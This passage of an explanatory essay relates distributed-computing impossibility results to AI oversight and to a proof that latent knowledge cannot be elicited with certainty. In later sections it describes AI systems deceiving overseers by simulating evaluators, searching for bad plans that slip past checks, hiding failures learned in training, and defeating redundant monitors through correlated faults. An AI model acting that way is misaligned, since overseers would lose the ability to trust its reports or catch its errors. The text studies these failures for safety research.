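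A long delay affecting every message is worse for progress. D starts attempt 2, but before its proposal arrives, A gives up waiting and starts attempt 3. The servers that have joined attempt 3 refuse D's proposal, so D starts attempt 4, and so on. This could continue as long as the delay lasts, and if the delay never ends, the result is an endless run of the kind the 1985 proof constructs. Neither Ann nor Ben gets the lock in the meantime, but the servers never give it to both. They decide once the timing is good long enough for one leader to finish an attempt.

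### How well the timing assumption holds in practice

Chubby, a Google service that manages locks and small files for the company's other systems, uses Paxos to keep its servers consistent. Gilbert and Lynch explain that the design suits Chubby because the servers in a group are usually in one data centre, where messages are fast and reliable. Users can still expect occasional delays when the leader changes.

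An early record of Chubby covering 700 days listed nine outages of at least 30 seconds, six of them related to the network. In 2017 Google put the average availability of Chubby groups with servers in different regions at 99.99958 percent, or a little over two minutes of downtime a year, again counting only outages of at least 30 seconds. Chubby was so reliable that, from 2009, Google's engineers deliberately caused periodic outages to make sure they still understood what depended on it.

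Spanner, Google's global database, uses Paxos to fix the main weakness of two-phase commit, which is that one crashed computer can block everyone. Each participant in a Spanner transaction is a group of servers running Paxos, so it can keep working as long as most of its servers do. If the network splits, any part of a group without a majority stops accepting updates, which keeps the copies of the data from diverging.

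Google reported in 2017 that Spanner was available more than 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Network problems accounted for 7.6 percent of its internal incidents. User errors, such as overloading or misconfiguring the database, accounted for 52.5 percent, software bugs for 13.3 percent, and problems with servers, power and similar infrastructure for 12.1 percent. Not every incident caused an outage, and no large outage was due to the network. The two largest came from bugs that affected every copy of a particular database at once. These bugs violated the assumption that most of the copies would keep working, and good timing could not have helped.

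Other internet services have been much less reliable. Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, studied 597 unplanned outages at 32 popular services between 2009 and 2015. According to *Paper Review* (2016), a summary of their study, 27 of the services fell below 99.9 percent availability in their worst year, and 10 fell below 99 percent, or more than three and a half days of downtime. The comparison is rough because these figures are from each service's worst year and the services could fail for reasons unrelated to consensus.

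Google also has unusual control over its network. Spanner's traffic between data centres travels over private lines, typically with at least three independent fibre connections to each centre. Engineers also try to limit how many paths or copies a faulty update can affect. Google's spending on this network is largely why eventual synchrony is a safe assumption for Spanner.

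## How to tell whether a proof ends the search or names an assumption to change

Researchers found a way around the 1985 theorem within a few years, but other limits in distributed computing have stood for decades, so designers buy extra machines, change their tools or accept some risk. Comparing the two outcomes suggests how to read a new impossibility proof, including one about AI oversight.

### Two generals and a lossy link

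People usually explain one of the oldest limits with a story about two generals camped on either side of a valley that the enemy holds. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn but cannot know whether it arrived, so General B sends back a confirmation. B cannot know whether the confirmation arrived, so A would have to confirm that too, and so on.

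Lynch outlines a proof that no number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some plan works, and take a run in which several messages arrive and both generals attack. If the enemy had captured the last messenger who got through, the general who sent that messenger would notice no difference and would still attack. The generals must act alike, so the other one would attack too. Repeating this step removes the messages one by one until none arrives, and both generals still attack.

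What each general wants can change in the same way. If A had not wanted to attack, B would still have heard nothing and would still attack, so A would have to attack too. If B had not wanted to attack either, A would still attack for the same reason, and B would have to join. The plan therefore makes both generals attack when neither wants to, which no sensible plan would do.

In practice, people accept a small risk. A can send ten messengers at once and attack regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. If each messenger has an even chance of capture, independently of the others, A attacks alone with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. Twenty messengers reduce this to about one in a million, but no number reduces it to zero.

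### Computers that may do anything

A computer with an arbitrary, or Byzantine, fault can do anything, such as sending 0 to one computer and 1 to another, whereas a crashed computer only stops sending messages. A defect or an attacker may cause a Byzantine fault. Around 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, without signed messages, reaching agreement despite *f* such faults takes more than 3*f* computers, so three computers are too few to tolerate one fault.

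Lynch's favourite proof of this, worked out with Michael Fischer and Michael Merritt, starts with the supposition that three computers *p*, *q* and *r* have a protocol that survives one fault. We then connect two copies of each in a ring, in the order p₀, q₀, r₀, p₁, q₁, r₁, and give each copy its subscript as input. Every *p* sits between a *q* and an *r*, and likewise for the others, so each copy can run the protocol as if there were only three computers.

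None of the six computers is faulty, but any two neighbours receive messages they might also receive in a system of three whose third member is faulty, because a faulty computer may send anything. The protocol's guarantees therefore apply to each pair of neighbours.

| Neighbours in the ring | Three-computer system that looks the same to them | What they must output |
|---|---|---|
| p₀ and q₀ | *p* and *q* have input 0, and *r* is faulty | Both 0 |
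| q₁ and r₁ | *q* and *r* have input 1, and *p* is faulty | Both 1 |
| r₁ and p₀ | *r* has input 1, *p* has input 0, and *q* is faulty | The same value |

So p₀ outputs 0 and r₁ outputs 1, although they are neighbours and their outputs have to match. Therefore, no such protocol can exist. Replacing each computer with a group extends the argument to larger systems in which a third of the computers are faulty.

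Tossing coins got around the 1985 theorem, but it helps much less here. Lynch cites a proof by Karlin and Yao that even a randomized protocol with this few computers can succeed with probability at most 2/3.

Signatures help more, because the proof no longer works if every computer signs its messages and forgery is impossible. In the ring, r₁ can pass on to p₀ what it received from q₁, whose input is 1. In the matching system of three, *q* has input 0, so a faulty *r* could send the same reports only by forging them. In a synchronous network with signatures, one computer can send an order to the rest, and all the working computers can agree on the same order no matter how many others are faulty.

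Designers have used both remedies. Some use more machines, four to survive one arbitrary fault or seven to survive two, while others use signatures and assume nobody can forge them. Under eventual synchrony, more than half of the servers have to keep working, which leaves designers less choice. They use three servers to survive one crash and five to survive two.

### A network that never splits

The CAP theorem is a better-known limit that people easily misread. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed that a web service can have at most two of three properties, whose initials give the theorem its name. Gilbert and Lynch explain them using a service that keeps a value on several servers. Consistency means every answer is correct, as if a single computer handled all the requests. Availability means every request eventually gets an answer. Partition tolerance means the service copes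 with a partition, which is a split of the network into parts that cannot communicate.

The proof compares two cases in which the network has cut one server off from the rest. A client has stored *v*₁ on that server in one case and *v*₂ in the other. Another client then requests the value from a different server, which can't distinguish the cases because it has received no messages about the update. Any answer it gives will be wrong in at least one case, and if it waits for the network to recover, the client may never get an answer.

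Several database developers took "two out of three" as a choice and announced that they had picked consistency and availability. Hale (2010) replied in *You Can't Sacrifice Partition Tolerance* that nobody can pick this combination for a service with several servers, because it would need a network that never loses or delays a message. Failures are also common in large systems. If each machine has a 99.9 percent chance of getting through some period without failing, a cluster of 40 has about a 96 percent chance of having no failures in that period.

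Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, explains that partition tolerance is an assumption that the network may split, not a feature of a protocol. Developers can leave out the assumption, but the network may still split. If it does, a database designed without the assumption may keep refusing requests after the network recovers, or may delete data.

Hale made a mistake too, by counting a crashed machine as a kind of partition. The database researcher Michael Stonebraker objected that the other machines can take over when one crashes. Hale conceded the point, because the theorem requires answers only from machines that are still running.

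Kleppmann noticed a gap in the original proof of the CAP theorem, which Gilbert and Lynch published in 2002. The proof assumes that the first client's update finishes before the second client's request begins, but availability only requires an answer eventually. If every partition ends at some point, the servers can wait, exchange messages and then answer correctly. The 2002 theorem therefore holds only if a partition can last forever. In that case, even a much weaker kind of consistency, in which all copies of the data eventually match, is impossible. People often cite CAP as a reason to prefer this weaker kind, but the 2002 theorem does not distinguish between the two.

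The theorem's definition of availability also differs from the everyday one. A service can take a week to answer each request and still count as available, while a service with excellent uptime may not count, because a server that loses contact with its leader has to reject updates.

Many designers have used the CAP theorem well by deciding separately what each part of a service needs. Gilbert and Lynch suggest that in an online shop, the shopping cart can always respond and occasionally lose an update, while the billing records must be correct even if the customer has to wait.

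### Three kinds of assumption

The developers who "chose" a network that never splits treated a fact about the world as a choice. An impossibility theorem usually combines facts about the world, choices of tools, and demands on the result, and it helps to sort them before trying to change any.

| Theorem | Facts about the world | Choices of tools | Demands on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two generals | Any message may get lost | Messengers only | Both attack or neither does, with certainty |
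| Three computers | One may do anything | Three machines, no signatures | The working machines agree |
| CAP | The network may split | Data on several servers | Every answer is correct, and every request gets one |
| Consensus (1985) | Delays have no limit, and one computer may crash | Deterministic computers | Agreement, validity and certain termination |

Whether an assumption is open to change can depend on who is reading the proof. A company that rents its network connections has to accept their delays. Google has some control over delay because it runs Spanner's traffic over private lines, but it still has to assume that the network will sometimes fail.

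### Reading a proof step by step

The history of these theorems suggests a procedure for reading a new one:

1. Restate the theorem as a model of the world, a set of tools, a requirement and a quantifier.
2. Sort the assumptions into facts about the world, choices of tools and demands on the result.
3. Delete each assumption in turn and see whether the proof still works.
4. Where it doesn't, look for the weakest replacement under which a method exists.
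5. Check that the replacement holds where people will use the system.
6. Ask how anyone would notice if it stopped holding.
7. State the new guarantee, including what it leaves out.

Restating a theorem can reveal that its conclusion is hidden among its assumptions. In 1932 John von Neumann published what seemed to be a proof that no theory with hidden variables could complete quantum mechanics. Three years later Grete Hermann objected that one of its formal assumptions amounted to the conclusion. Dardashti (2021) points out in *No-go Theorems* that such proofs have stopped whole research programmes, so mistakes about them can do harm. Lynch warns that very abstract assumptions may describe no real system, so it is worth checking that at least one interesting system satisfies them.

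The list of tools also needs checking for gaps, because an impossibility proof rules out only the methods it covers. The blog post *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible* (2009) illustrates this with a cartoon in which a defender of a wooden fort, under attack from burning arrows, asks whether the attackers are allowed to do that. A proof about methods that use only a model's answers does not rule out probes.

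Even assumptions that look like technicalities are worth deleting. Lynch, Yishay Mansour and Alan Fekete studied how to deliver messages reliably over a link that may lose or delay packets. Each packet carries a header, such as a number, that helps the receiver tell new packets from old ones. They proved that a fixed set of headers is not enough. The link can hold back some packets while it delivers messages, then release them later so that the receiver accepts a message nobody sent.

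Their proof also assumed a limit on how many packets a message needs when everything goes well. Lynch doubts that a network designer would have realised that the result needed this assumption. Lynch's group was trying to prove that no protocol could work with a fixed set of headers and no such limit when they heard that Hagit Attiya and colleagues had found one. That protocol proves the assumption is necessary, but it has no practical use because it sends more and more packets for each successive message and so keeps getting slower.

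If a proof fails without some assumption, that doesn't mean a method exists. Someone still has to find the method or a better proof, and it is hard to predict which they will find. Lynch's intuitions about this have been wrong "about 50%" of the time, so Lynch recommends alternating between the two. The reason one algorithm fails may apply to every algorithm, and the reason a proof fails may suggest an algorithm.

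This happened with the printer problem, in a version where *n* programs share one variable. Lynch and colleagues had a proof that guaranteeing every program its turn requires at least *n*/2 values, under a technical assumption about what the programs remember. They expected the true minimum to be *n*, since with fewer values the programs could not all record their presence separately. Every attempt to prove this failed, but in ways that showed what a correct algorithm would have to look like. They eventually found one that needs only about *n*/2 values.

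A weaker replacement assumption, such as the weakest failure detector that makes consensus possible, is easier to satisfy in practice. But it also matters what happens if the assumption turns out to be false, and one whose failure only causes delay is much safer to rely on. Paxos only stalls when its timing assumption fails, whereas a database that assumes the network never splits may lose data when it does.

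Lynch considers the last step, stating the new guarantee, one of the main benefits of impossibility results. Most developers will keep trying to do what a theorem rules out, often because their goals are flexible and a method that works with high enough probability would satisfy them. Because of the theorem, they then have to state what their system actually does. Lynch recalls one group of designers who were surprised to learn that the guarantee they believed their system provided was impossible. They continued the project but corrected their claims about the system.

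A proof ends the search for a way to meet a goal when the only assumptions left to change are facts about the world. The theorem then covers every tool designers could obtain, and they cannot weaken the requirement without giving up the goal. In the two generals problem, the proof ends the search if the generals insist on certainty, but not if they can accept a 0.1 percent risk.

People may not realise that their goal is more modest than the one a theorem rules out. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) discusses Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The US Forest Service still kept using participatory planning, and its plans became more sustainable. Presumably, good plans did not require everything on Arrow's list. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* concludes that the theorem has mattered most as a guide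 to later research on collective decisions, rather than as a list of things not to attempt.

### Where the comparison with oversight fails

Proofs about AI oversight have the same parts as proofs about networks, so the same procedure applies to them. But engineers looking for replacement assumptions for networks had several advantages that overseers of AI may lack.

The scheduler in the 1985 proof always picks the worst order of messages, but ordinary networks don't select for that order. Kleppmann argues that faults in most networks occur at random, last for a limited time and eventually get repaired. A protocol that could in theory run forever therefore almost always finishes. Training, by contrast, changes a model in whatever direction raises its score. If deceptive answers score higher than honest ones, training can make them common even if they were rare at first.

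Suppose a check misses one bad plan in a thousand. If an AI system proposes a single bad plan at random, the check will almost certainly catch it. But if the system searches through 10,000 bad plans for ones that pass, it will find about ten, and if the misses are independent, the chance of finding at least one is over 99.99 percent. A low error rate on randomly chosen cases is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a network. Developers can reduce the pressure to find plans that pass by keeping the check out of training, but they bring some of it back if they discard every model that fails the check and retrain until one passes.

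Failures are also easier to notice in a network than in oversight. When Paxos stalls, clients stop getting answers and an engineer can look for the cause, but when a method for getting honest answers fails, the overseers receive an answer that looks like any other. In the vault example, they would read that the diamond is safe. A lie violates a safety property, but the overseers could tell when it happened only if they already had the information they were asking for.

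Distributed systems can often wait when an assumption fails, which is usually less harmful than making a wrong decision. An AI model could similarly decline to answer, but only if it or another component can detect the failure and the model has not learned during training to hide it.

Changing a definition can also make it measurable. Kleppmann suggests replacing the theorem's notion of availability with the share of requests answered within a set time, such as 500 milliseconds. Engineers can then work out how network delay affects each kind of consistency. Under the strongest kind, reads and writes slow down as the network does, while under a weaker kind called causal consistency, neither has to wait. Engineers can compare these results with records of real delays to choose which kind to use.

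Overseers have no record of what a model believes. They can check its answers against facts they already know, but they most need its help with questions whose answers they don't know. This makes it hard to check an assumption such as "the model answers hard questions as honestly as easy ones" in the cases where it matters.

Research on Byzantine faults offers a partial reply, because it does assume a hostile party. The faulty computer in the ring argument may send anything, yet four computers in a synchronous network can run a protocol that tolerates it. The guarantee holds whatever caused the faulty behaviour, so it would also cover behaviour that training had selected. Some researchers have proposed applying the idea to AI by building systems from several modules that check one another.

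But the guarantee requires a limit on the number of faults, and a limit is hard to justify unless the faults are largely independent. Suppose the protocol runs on four computers and can tolerate only one faulty computer, and each has a 1 percent chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the chance that two or more are faulty is about 0.06 percent. Four copies of one AI model are unlikely to fail independently, because whatever leads one copy to deceive its overseers is likely to affect the others too. If all four always fail together, the chance of too many faults is 1 percent, the same as the chance that a single copy fails, so the extra copies add no protection. The bugs behind Spanner's two largest outages defeated its extra copies in the same way.

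Using models from different developers might make their faults more independent. But if the developers use similar data and training methods, their models may still fail in the same way, and the theory of Byzantine faults doesn't indicate how often this would happen.

Agreement also does not make an answer true. A Byzantine protocol guarantees that the working computers settle on one value, and that if they all start with the same value, they settle on that one. If three of four models are honest but wrongly report that the diamond is safe, they will agree on that answer. The fourth may have correctly reported the theft, but the protocol cannot distinguish its report from a false alarm sent by a faulty model.

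A replacement assumption for oversight has to meet a higher standard than one for a network. It should hold even for a model that training has selected to pass the check, and overseers should be able to discover that the assumption has failed before they act on the model's answer. The assumption that most trained models turn out to be honest meets neither condition, even if it is true.

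## The proof that latent knowledge cannot be elicited with certainty

Christiano and colleagues had argued informally that mistakes in the training labels favour a model that simulates the evaluator, and that even training with perfect labels can't distinguish this model from an honest one. Friedl and colleagues turned both arguments into theorems. They had to define honesty, capability and training exactly, and how much the theorems rule out depends on those definitions.

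### A diagram of a code checker

One example is an AI system that reads code and reports whether it is correct. An engineer labels a set of code samples, and training rewards the system for giving the same labels. The developers then want to use the system on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

Friedl and colleagues describe such systems with causal influence diagrams, graphs that show which variables directly affect which others. An arrow into a decision shows what the system can see when it decides. The diagram for the code checker needs four main variables.

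| Variable | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *Y* | Chance | Whether the code is correct |
| *D* | Decision | The system's answer |
| *E* | Chance | The engineer's verdict |
| *U* | Utility | The reward, which is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 otherwise |

When the code is simple, an arrow runs from *Y* to *E* because the engineer can see whether the code works. When a fault is well hidden, that arrow is missing and the engineer has to guess from other evidence. No arrow runs directly from *Y* to *U*, so the reward reflects the truth only as far as the engineer's verdict does.

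The system can know more than the engineer even if both have the same data. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its laser scans to a human operator. The operator receives every point but can't interpret the scans, while the drone can use them to work out the size and distance of nearby objects.

### Honest answers and capable agents

Friedl and colleagues call the trained system an agent and use two diagrams with the same variables, one for the real environment and one for the agent's beliefs about it. An answer *y* is honest if no other possible answer *ŷ* is more probable according to the agent's beliefs:

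*Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)*

Suppose the code checker has to name which of three functions contains a bug, and it assigns them probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. The honest answer is the first function, even though the checker assigns a 60 percent chance to that answer being wrong. An agent counts as honest only if all its answers are honest.

An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest expected reward possible in every set of circumstances. In another of the paper's examples, an agent uses a weather station's reports to answer questions about the weather, and its reward depends on the actual weather. If the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", a robustly capable agent that learns of the fault stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

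A training strategy consists of a reward, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm. The reward can depend only on variables the developers can observe. The data can come only from situations available to them, which are usually a small fraction of those the agent could later face.

The proofs use two further definitions. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both in every training circumstance. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", training may produce either one.

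### When honest answers are also true

The paper's positive result, Theorem 4.1, gives conditions under which an agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The agent must observe enough to settle the question, and it must be capable enough to use what it observes.

The proof builds on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which showed that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, however it was built or trained. The closer the agent gets to the maximum reward, the closer its probabilities are to the true ones.

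If the observations settle the question, the true probability of the right answer is 1. An agent whose probabilities are off by at most 0.3 therefore gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.7 and all the others at most 0.3 combined, so its best guess is correct. The same holds for any error below 0.5.

These conditions exclude many ordinary questions. The example of the football referee whose linesmen are right 99 percent of the time doesn't meet them, because the linesmen's reports never establish with certainty whether a player is offside. The earlier result also applies only to "almost all" environments, and only to tasks in which the agent's decision affects only its own reward.

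Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when the conditions fail. If an infallible video review checks every call and the referee earns a point for each correct one, the referee does best by always making the call most likely to be correct. That policy is honest even when a call turns out to be wrong. However, developers rarely have an infallible reviewer.

### Predictable mistakes during training

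An evaluator's mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it is an evaluation simulator.

The agent earns a point when its answer matches the verdict, so its best answer to any question is the most probable verdict. A robustly capable agent gives that answer by definition. But it has also learned enough about its environment to consider a different answer more likely to be true, so the answer it gives is not honest.

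Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code and makes 30 predictable mistakes, all by passing code with the same kind of hidden fault. An honest agent that recognises the fault gets all 1,000 answers right but scores only 970, while the simulator gets 30 answers wrong and scores 1,000. Training that selects for the highest score will favour the simulator.

For a yes-or-no question whose answer the agent knows, unpredictable mistakes have this effect only when the evaluator is wrong more than half the time. If the engineer misses that kind of fault 40 percent of the time, with no pattern the agent can detect, the most probable verdict is still "incorrect", and the agent still gets the most reward on average by answering honestly. If the engineer misses it 60 percent of the time, the agent does better by calling the faulty code correct.

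The theorem applies only to agents that earn the maximum reward, and real training may stop short of that. In the example, the honest agent falls only 3 percent short of the maximum. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some but not all of the weaker model's errors. Errors that follow a simple rule, such as agreeing with whatever the user claims, are harder to avoid because learning the rule raises the score on many examples at once.

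The proof also covers only the circumstances that occur in training. An agent could copy the engineer's 30 mistakes in those circumstances and answer honestly in all others. It would have to simulate the engineer everywhere only if it earned the maximum possible reward from the engineer's verdicts everywhere.

### Perfect feedback during training

Developers could try to remove the mistakes in the labels. Christiano and colleagues saw several promising ways to do so, such as training another AI to point out labels that might be wrong. They considered these mistakes a smaller obstacle than choosing between two models that both fit perfect data.

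Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes, but only outside training, and that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents. Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator will accept. In training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers achieve both goals and the environment is ambiguous between them. An agent that always pursues the evaluator's approval is therefore optimal in training, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. Outside training, the evaluator is wrong on some questions, and on those the agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

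Suppose the engineer now labels all 1,000 pieces of code correctly, so that both agents score 1,000. The developers then ask about 100 harder pieces, and the engineer would be wrong about 40 of them. If the honest agent recognises every fault, it gets all 100 right, while the simulator gets 60. But if the engineer marked these answers, the simulator would score 100 and the honest agent 60. Training on the harder questions with the engineer's labels would therefore favour the simulator.

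The evaluator in the theorem is better than most real ones. It reasons correctly from what it can see and reports its own best guess. Its only weakness is that it can't see everything, and adding other weaknesses would not help the developers.

The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but it gives no probability. It would still hold if training produced one once in a million attempts. The paper's title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, therefore goes further than its theorem, which rules out only a guarantee of success. A developer could train an honest agent with one of these strategies without contradicting the proof.

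### Sorting the assumptions

The claim is that *for every* indifferent strategy with behavioural feedback, *there is some* dishonest agent that the strategy may produce. The table sorts the assumptions behind the two theorems about dishonest agents and shows what happens without each one.

| Assumption | Kind | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator is sometimes wrong outside training | Fact about the world, which developers can partly change | Matching the evaluator always means telling the truth |
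| Feedback depends only on behaviour | Choice of tools | Agents that give the same answers can get different scores |
| The strategy is indifferent | What developers know about their tools | They may be able to rule out the simulator |
| Honesty must be certain | Demand on the result | The theorem sets no limit on how likely honesty can be |
| The agent earns the maximum reward in training | Demand on the result | An honest agent that loses a few points is acceptable |
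| Each answer is a single best guess | Demand on the result | Asking for probabilities leaves the same problem |
| The agent and the developers use the same variables | Simplification | The problem becomes harder |

Most of the theorem's assumptions are not facts about the world, so researchers can still look for ways to elicit latent knowledge. Developers might use evidence from inside the model, help the evaluator judge harder questions, or accept less than certainty.

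The last assumption in the table, a shared set of variables, makes the developers' task easier. Without it, a very advanced agent may think in terms that don't correspond to human ones, and it is then unclear what an honest answer to a human question would be. Friedl and colleagues prove that developers cannot guarantee success even with this assumption.

Researchers could ask for probabilities instead of best guesses, and score them with rules that economists and statisticians have designed so that a forecaster does best only by reporting its real probabilities. These rules work only if researchers know what actually happened. If the engineer's verdict takes the place of the truth, the agent scores best by reporting the probability that the engineer will approve. An agent that is 95 percent sure the code is faulty, but expects the engineer to pass it nine times out of ten, would report a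 90 percent chance that the code is correct.

More tests of behaviour don't remove the problem either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It might have learned either of two models of the disease, which make identical predictions about everything it sees in training. The developers consider using it for patients whose blood pressure another drug keeps at a fixed level. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds for 20 percent of these patients and the second for 80 percent. Under the other, the first succeeds for 80 percent and the second for 40 percent. No amount of data from the original patients can show which treatment the AI will choose for the new ones.

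In that example the observers at least know what the AI is trying to maximise. Bellot and colleagues show that if observers assume nothing about how the AI's real goal relates to the training reward, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision in the new circumstances. Assuming a strong statistical link between the goal and the reward can narrow the possibilities, although in the medical example it still doesn't exclude either treatment.

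### How much depends on indifference

Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on the indifference assumption, which is that, for all the developers know, training may produce any agent that is optimal in training. It follows that training may produce the simulator if the simulator is optimal, and the rest of the proof shows that it is. Hermann found that the conclusion of von Neumann's proof about quantum mechanics was already among its assumptions. That is not quite true of Theorem 5.2, but its conclusion is close to its assumptions.

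The paper's abstract leaves out the indifference assumption. It states the result for every strategy whose feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour, but such feedback doesn't make a strategy indifferent. Two agents can score equally while the learning algorithm reliably finds one of them, for example because that one is simpler.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) observed a preference of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. The training reward had not favoured colour over shape, yet the agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to get there. Nobody knew before the test which goal the training strategy would produce, so it was indifferent between the two in Friedl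 and colleagues' sense. The test gave the researchers good evidence that it favoured colour.

Indifference therefore describes what developers know, and they can learn more. It also doesn't mean that the honest agent and the simulator are equally likely. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 blog post, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise a similar argument, that training will probably produce AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals because there are more possible systems of that kind. They reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always memorise their training data, since there are more ways to memorise than to generalise. Networks do generalise, so counting possibilities must be a poor guide to what training produces.

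Some critics replied in the post's comments that the serious arguments depend on which systems are simplest, and that nobody understands the biases of training well. Theorem 5.2 holds even if the post's objection is right, because it requires only that a simulator be possible. But the objection does count against reading the theorem as evidence that simulators are likely.

Christiano and colleagues worried about the biases of training for a different reason: the simulator may be simpler than the honest reporter. They describe a world that runs on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The AI tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of a few kinds of object. To report honestly on an object, the AI has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up. To simulate people, it needs only their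 rules about how objects behave. If the objects are large enough, simulating people could take less memory and computation than honest reporting. The example shows only that a bias towards simplicity could favour the simulator, and whether it does in real models is an empirical question.

### Why a moved coin is easier to fix

Theorem 5.2 follows from Lemma 1, a more general result in the same paper that isn't specific to question answering. If the training environment doesn't distinguish between two goals that diverge elsewhere, and training may produce any agent that is optimal in that environment, then it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Since it can happen to any learned goal, it isn't obvious why honesty should be a special problem.

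Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the general problem in CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

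Another maze was harder. The reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and Langosco and colleagues had to vary its position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location. But they could always see where the cheese was, so they could tell when the agent had missed it and create new mazes with the correct reward.

Developers who want honest answers can't do the same. To separate the honest agent from the simulator, they must reward the right answer to questions that the evaluator gets wrong. If they know the right answer, they can correct the evaluator's verdict, so the evaluator no longer gets the question wrong. If they don't know it, they will reward the simulator. This inability to find the agent's errors by checking its answers seems specific to ELK.

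People can still find some of the errors. A developer can secretly add a fault to working code and see whether the checker reports it, even if the engineer would miss it. This test exposes an agent that simulates the engineer. But the evaluator now consists of the engineer and the list of planted faults, and another agent could simulate that combination. It would report every fault a person could have planted and no others, much like the careful onlooker in Christiano and colleagues' game.

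Errors can also become visible later. Neptune was a latent variable for astronomers until 1846. They had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and then Johann Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected the calculated position by one degree. Similarly, faulty code may crash months after a checker approved it, and the developers can add the case to the training data. This improves the evaluator but doesn't make it perfect, since some faults never become visible and others appear only after causing serious harm.

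The errors are hidden only from the best evaluator the developers have at the time, and a better evaluator exposes more of them. Theorem 5.2 still applies as long as any errors are left. The same difficulty arises outside question answering, since the overseers of the vault couldn't find a clever theft by checking the footage. An honest agent could report the theft, but the overseers can't use the agent to check its own honesty.

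## Training methods that fall outside the elicitation proof

The elicitation proof covers training that scores only a model's answers, has no known bias toward either the honest model or the simulator, and never includes a question the evaluator gets wrong. Developers can try to change these conditions by scoring what happens inside the model, looking for training methods that favour honesty, or adding questions they know the evaluator gets wrong.

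### Feedback from inside the model

Suppose the code checker answers that a program is correct, and the engineer agrees. A second system, the reader, examines the checker's activations and reports whether the checker has detected a fault. If the reader reports that it has, the checker loses points despite the engineer's approval. An honest checker and one that simulates the engineer can then get different scores for the same answer. The theorem assumes this cannot happen. Friedl and colleagues suggest this kind of feedback as future work.

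An activation oracle could serve as the reader. It is a language model that answers questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by training a copy of the model they want to examine. They give the copy a question and a row of placeholders, and at each placeholder they add an activation from the examined model:

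*h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖*

Here *v* is the activation from the model being examined and *h* is the oracle's own activation at that point. The formula rescales *v* to the same length as *h*, so the oracle can handle activations from different layers without separate adjustments.

The oracle learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions the examined model had received, such as what tone to take. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true. The rest required the oracle to predict the text just before or after the passage that produced the activations. For a model with eight billion parameters, training took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

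Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models each steer the user towards a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability technique. On a model that follows coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. In one of the three secret-keeping tests, however, a method that used no activations did better than the oracle.

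A reader that misses most lies might still be good enough for training. Its accuracy matters less than whether it stays accurate during training. Suppose it flags 20 percent of the checker's lies and, by mistake, 5 percent of its honest answers. The checker earns one point for matching the engineer and loses eight if the reader flags its answer. On a question that the engineer gets wrong, a lie earns 1 − 0.2 × 8 = −0.6 points on average and an honest answer earns −0.05 × 8 = −0.4, so honesty scores better. But if training changes the checker's activations so that the reader flags only 5 percent of its lies, a lie earns +0.6 and lying scores better.

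The oracle has its own elicitation problem. Its trainers needed questions with known answers, so an oracle that reports what a person would conclude could score as well as one that reports what the examined model has computed. The secret-keeping tests provide some reassurance, because the secret never appeared in the text that produced the activations.

### Readers that need no labels

Natural language autoencoders, a newer kind of reader, do not need known answers. *From Correlation to Cause* describes the original version by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which trains two copies of the examined model together. One copy turns an activation into an English description, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for making the reconstruction close to the original.

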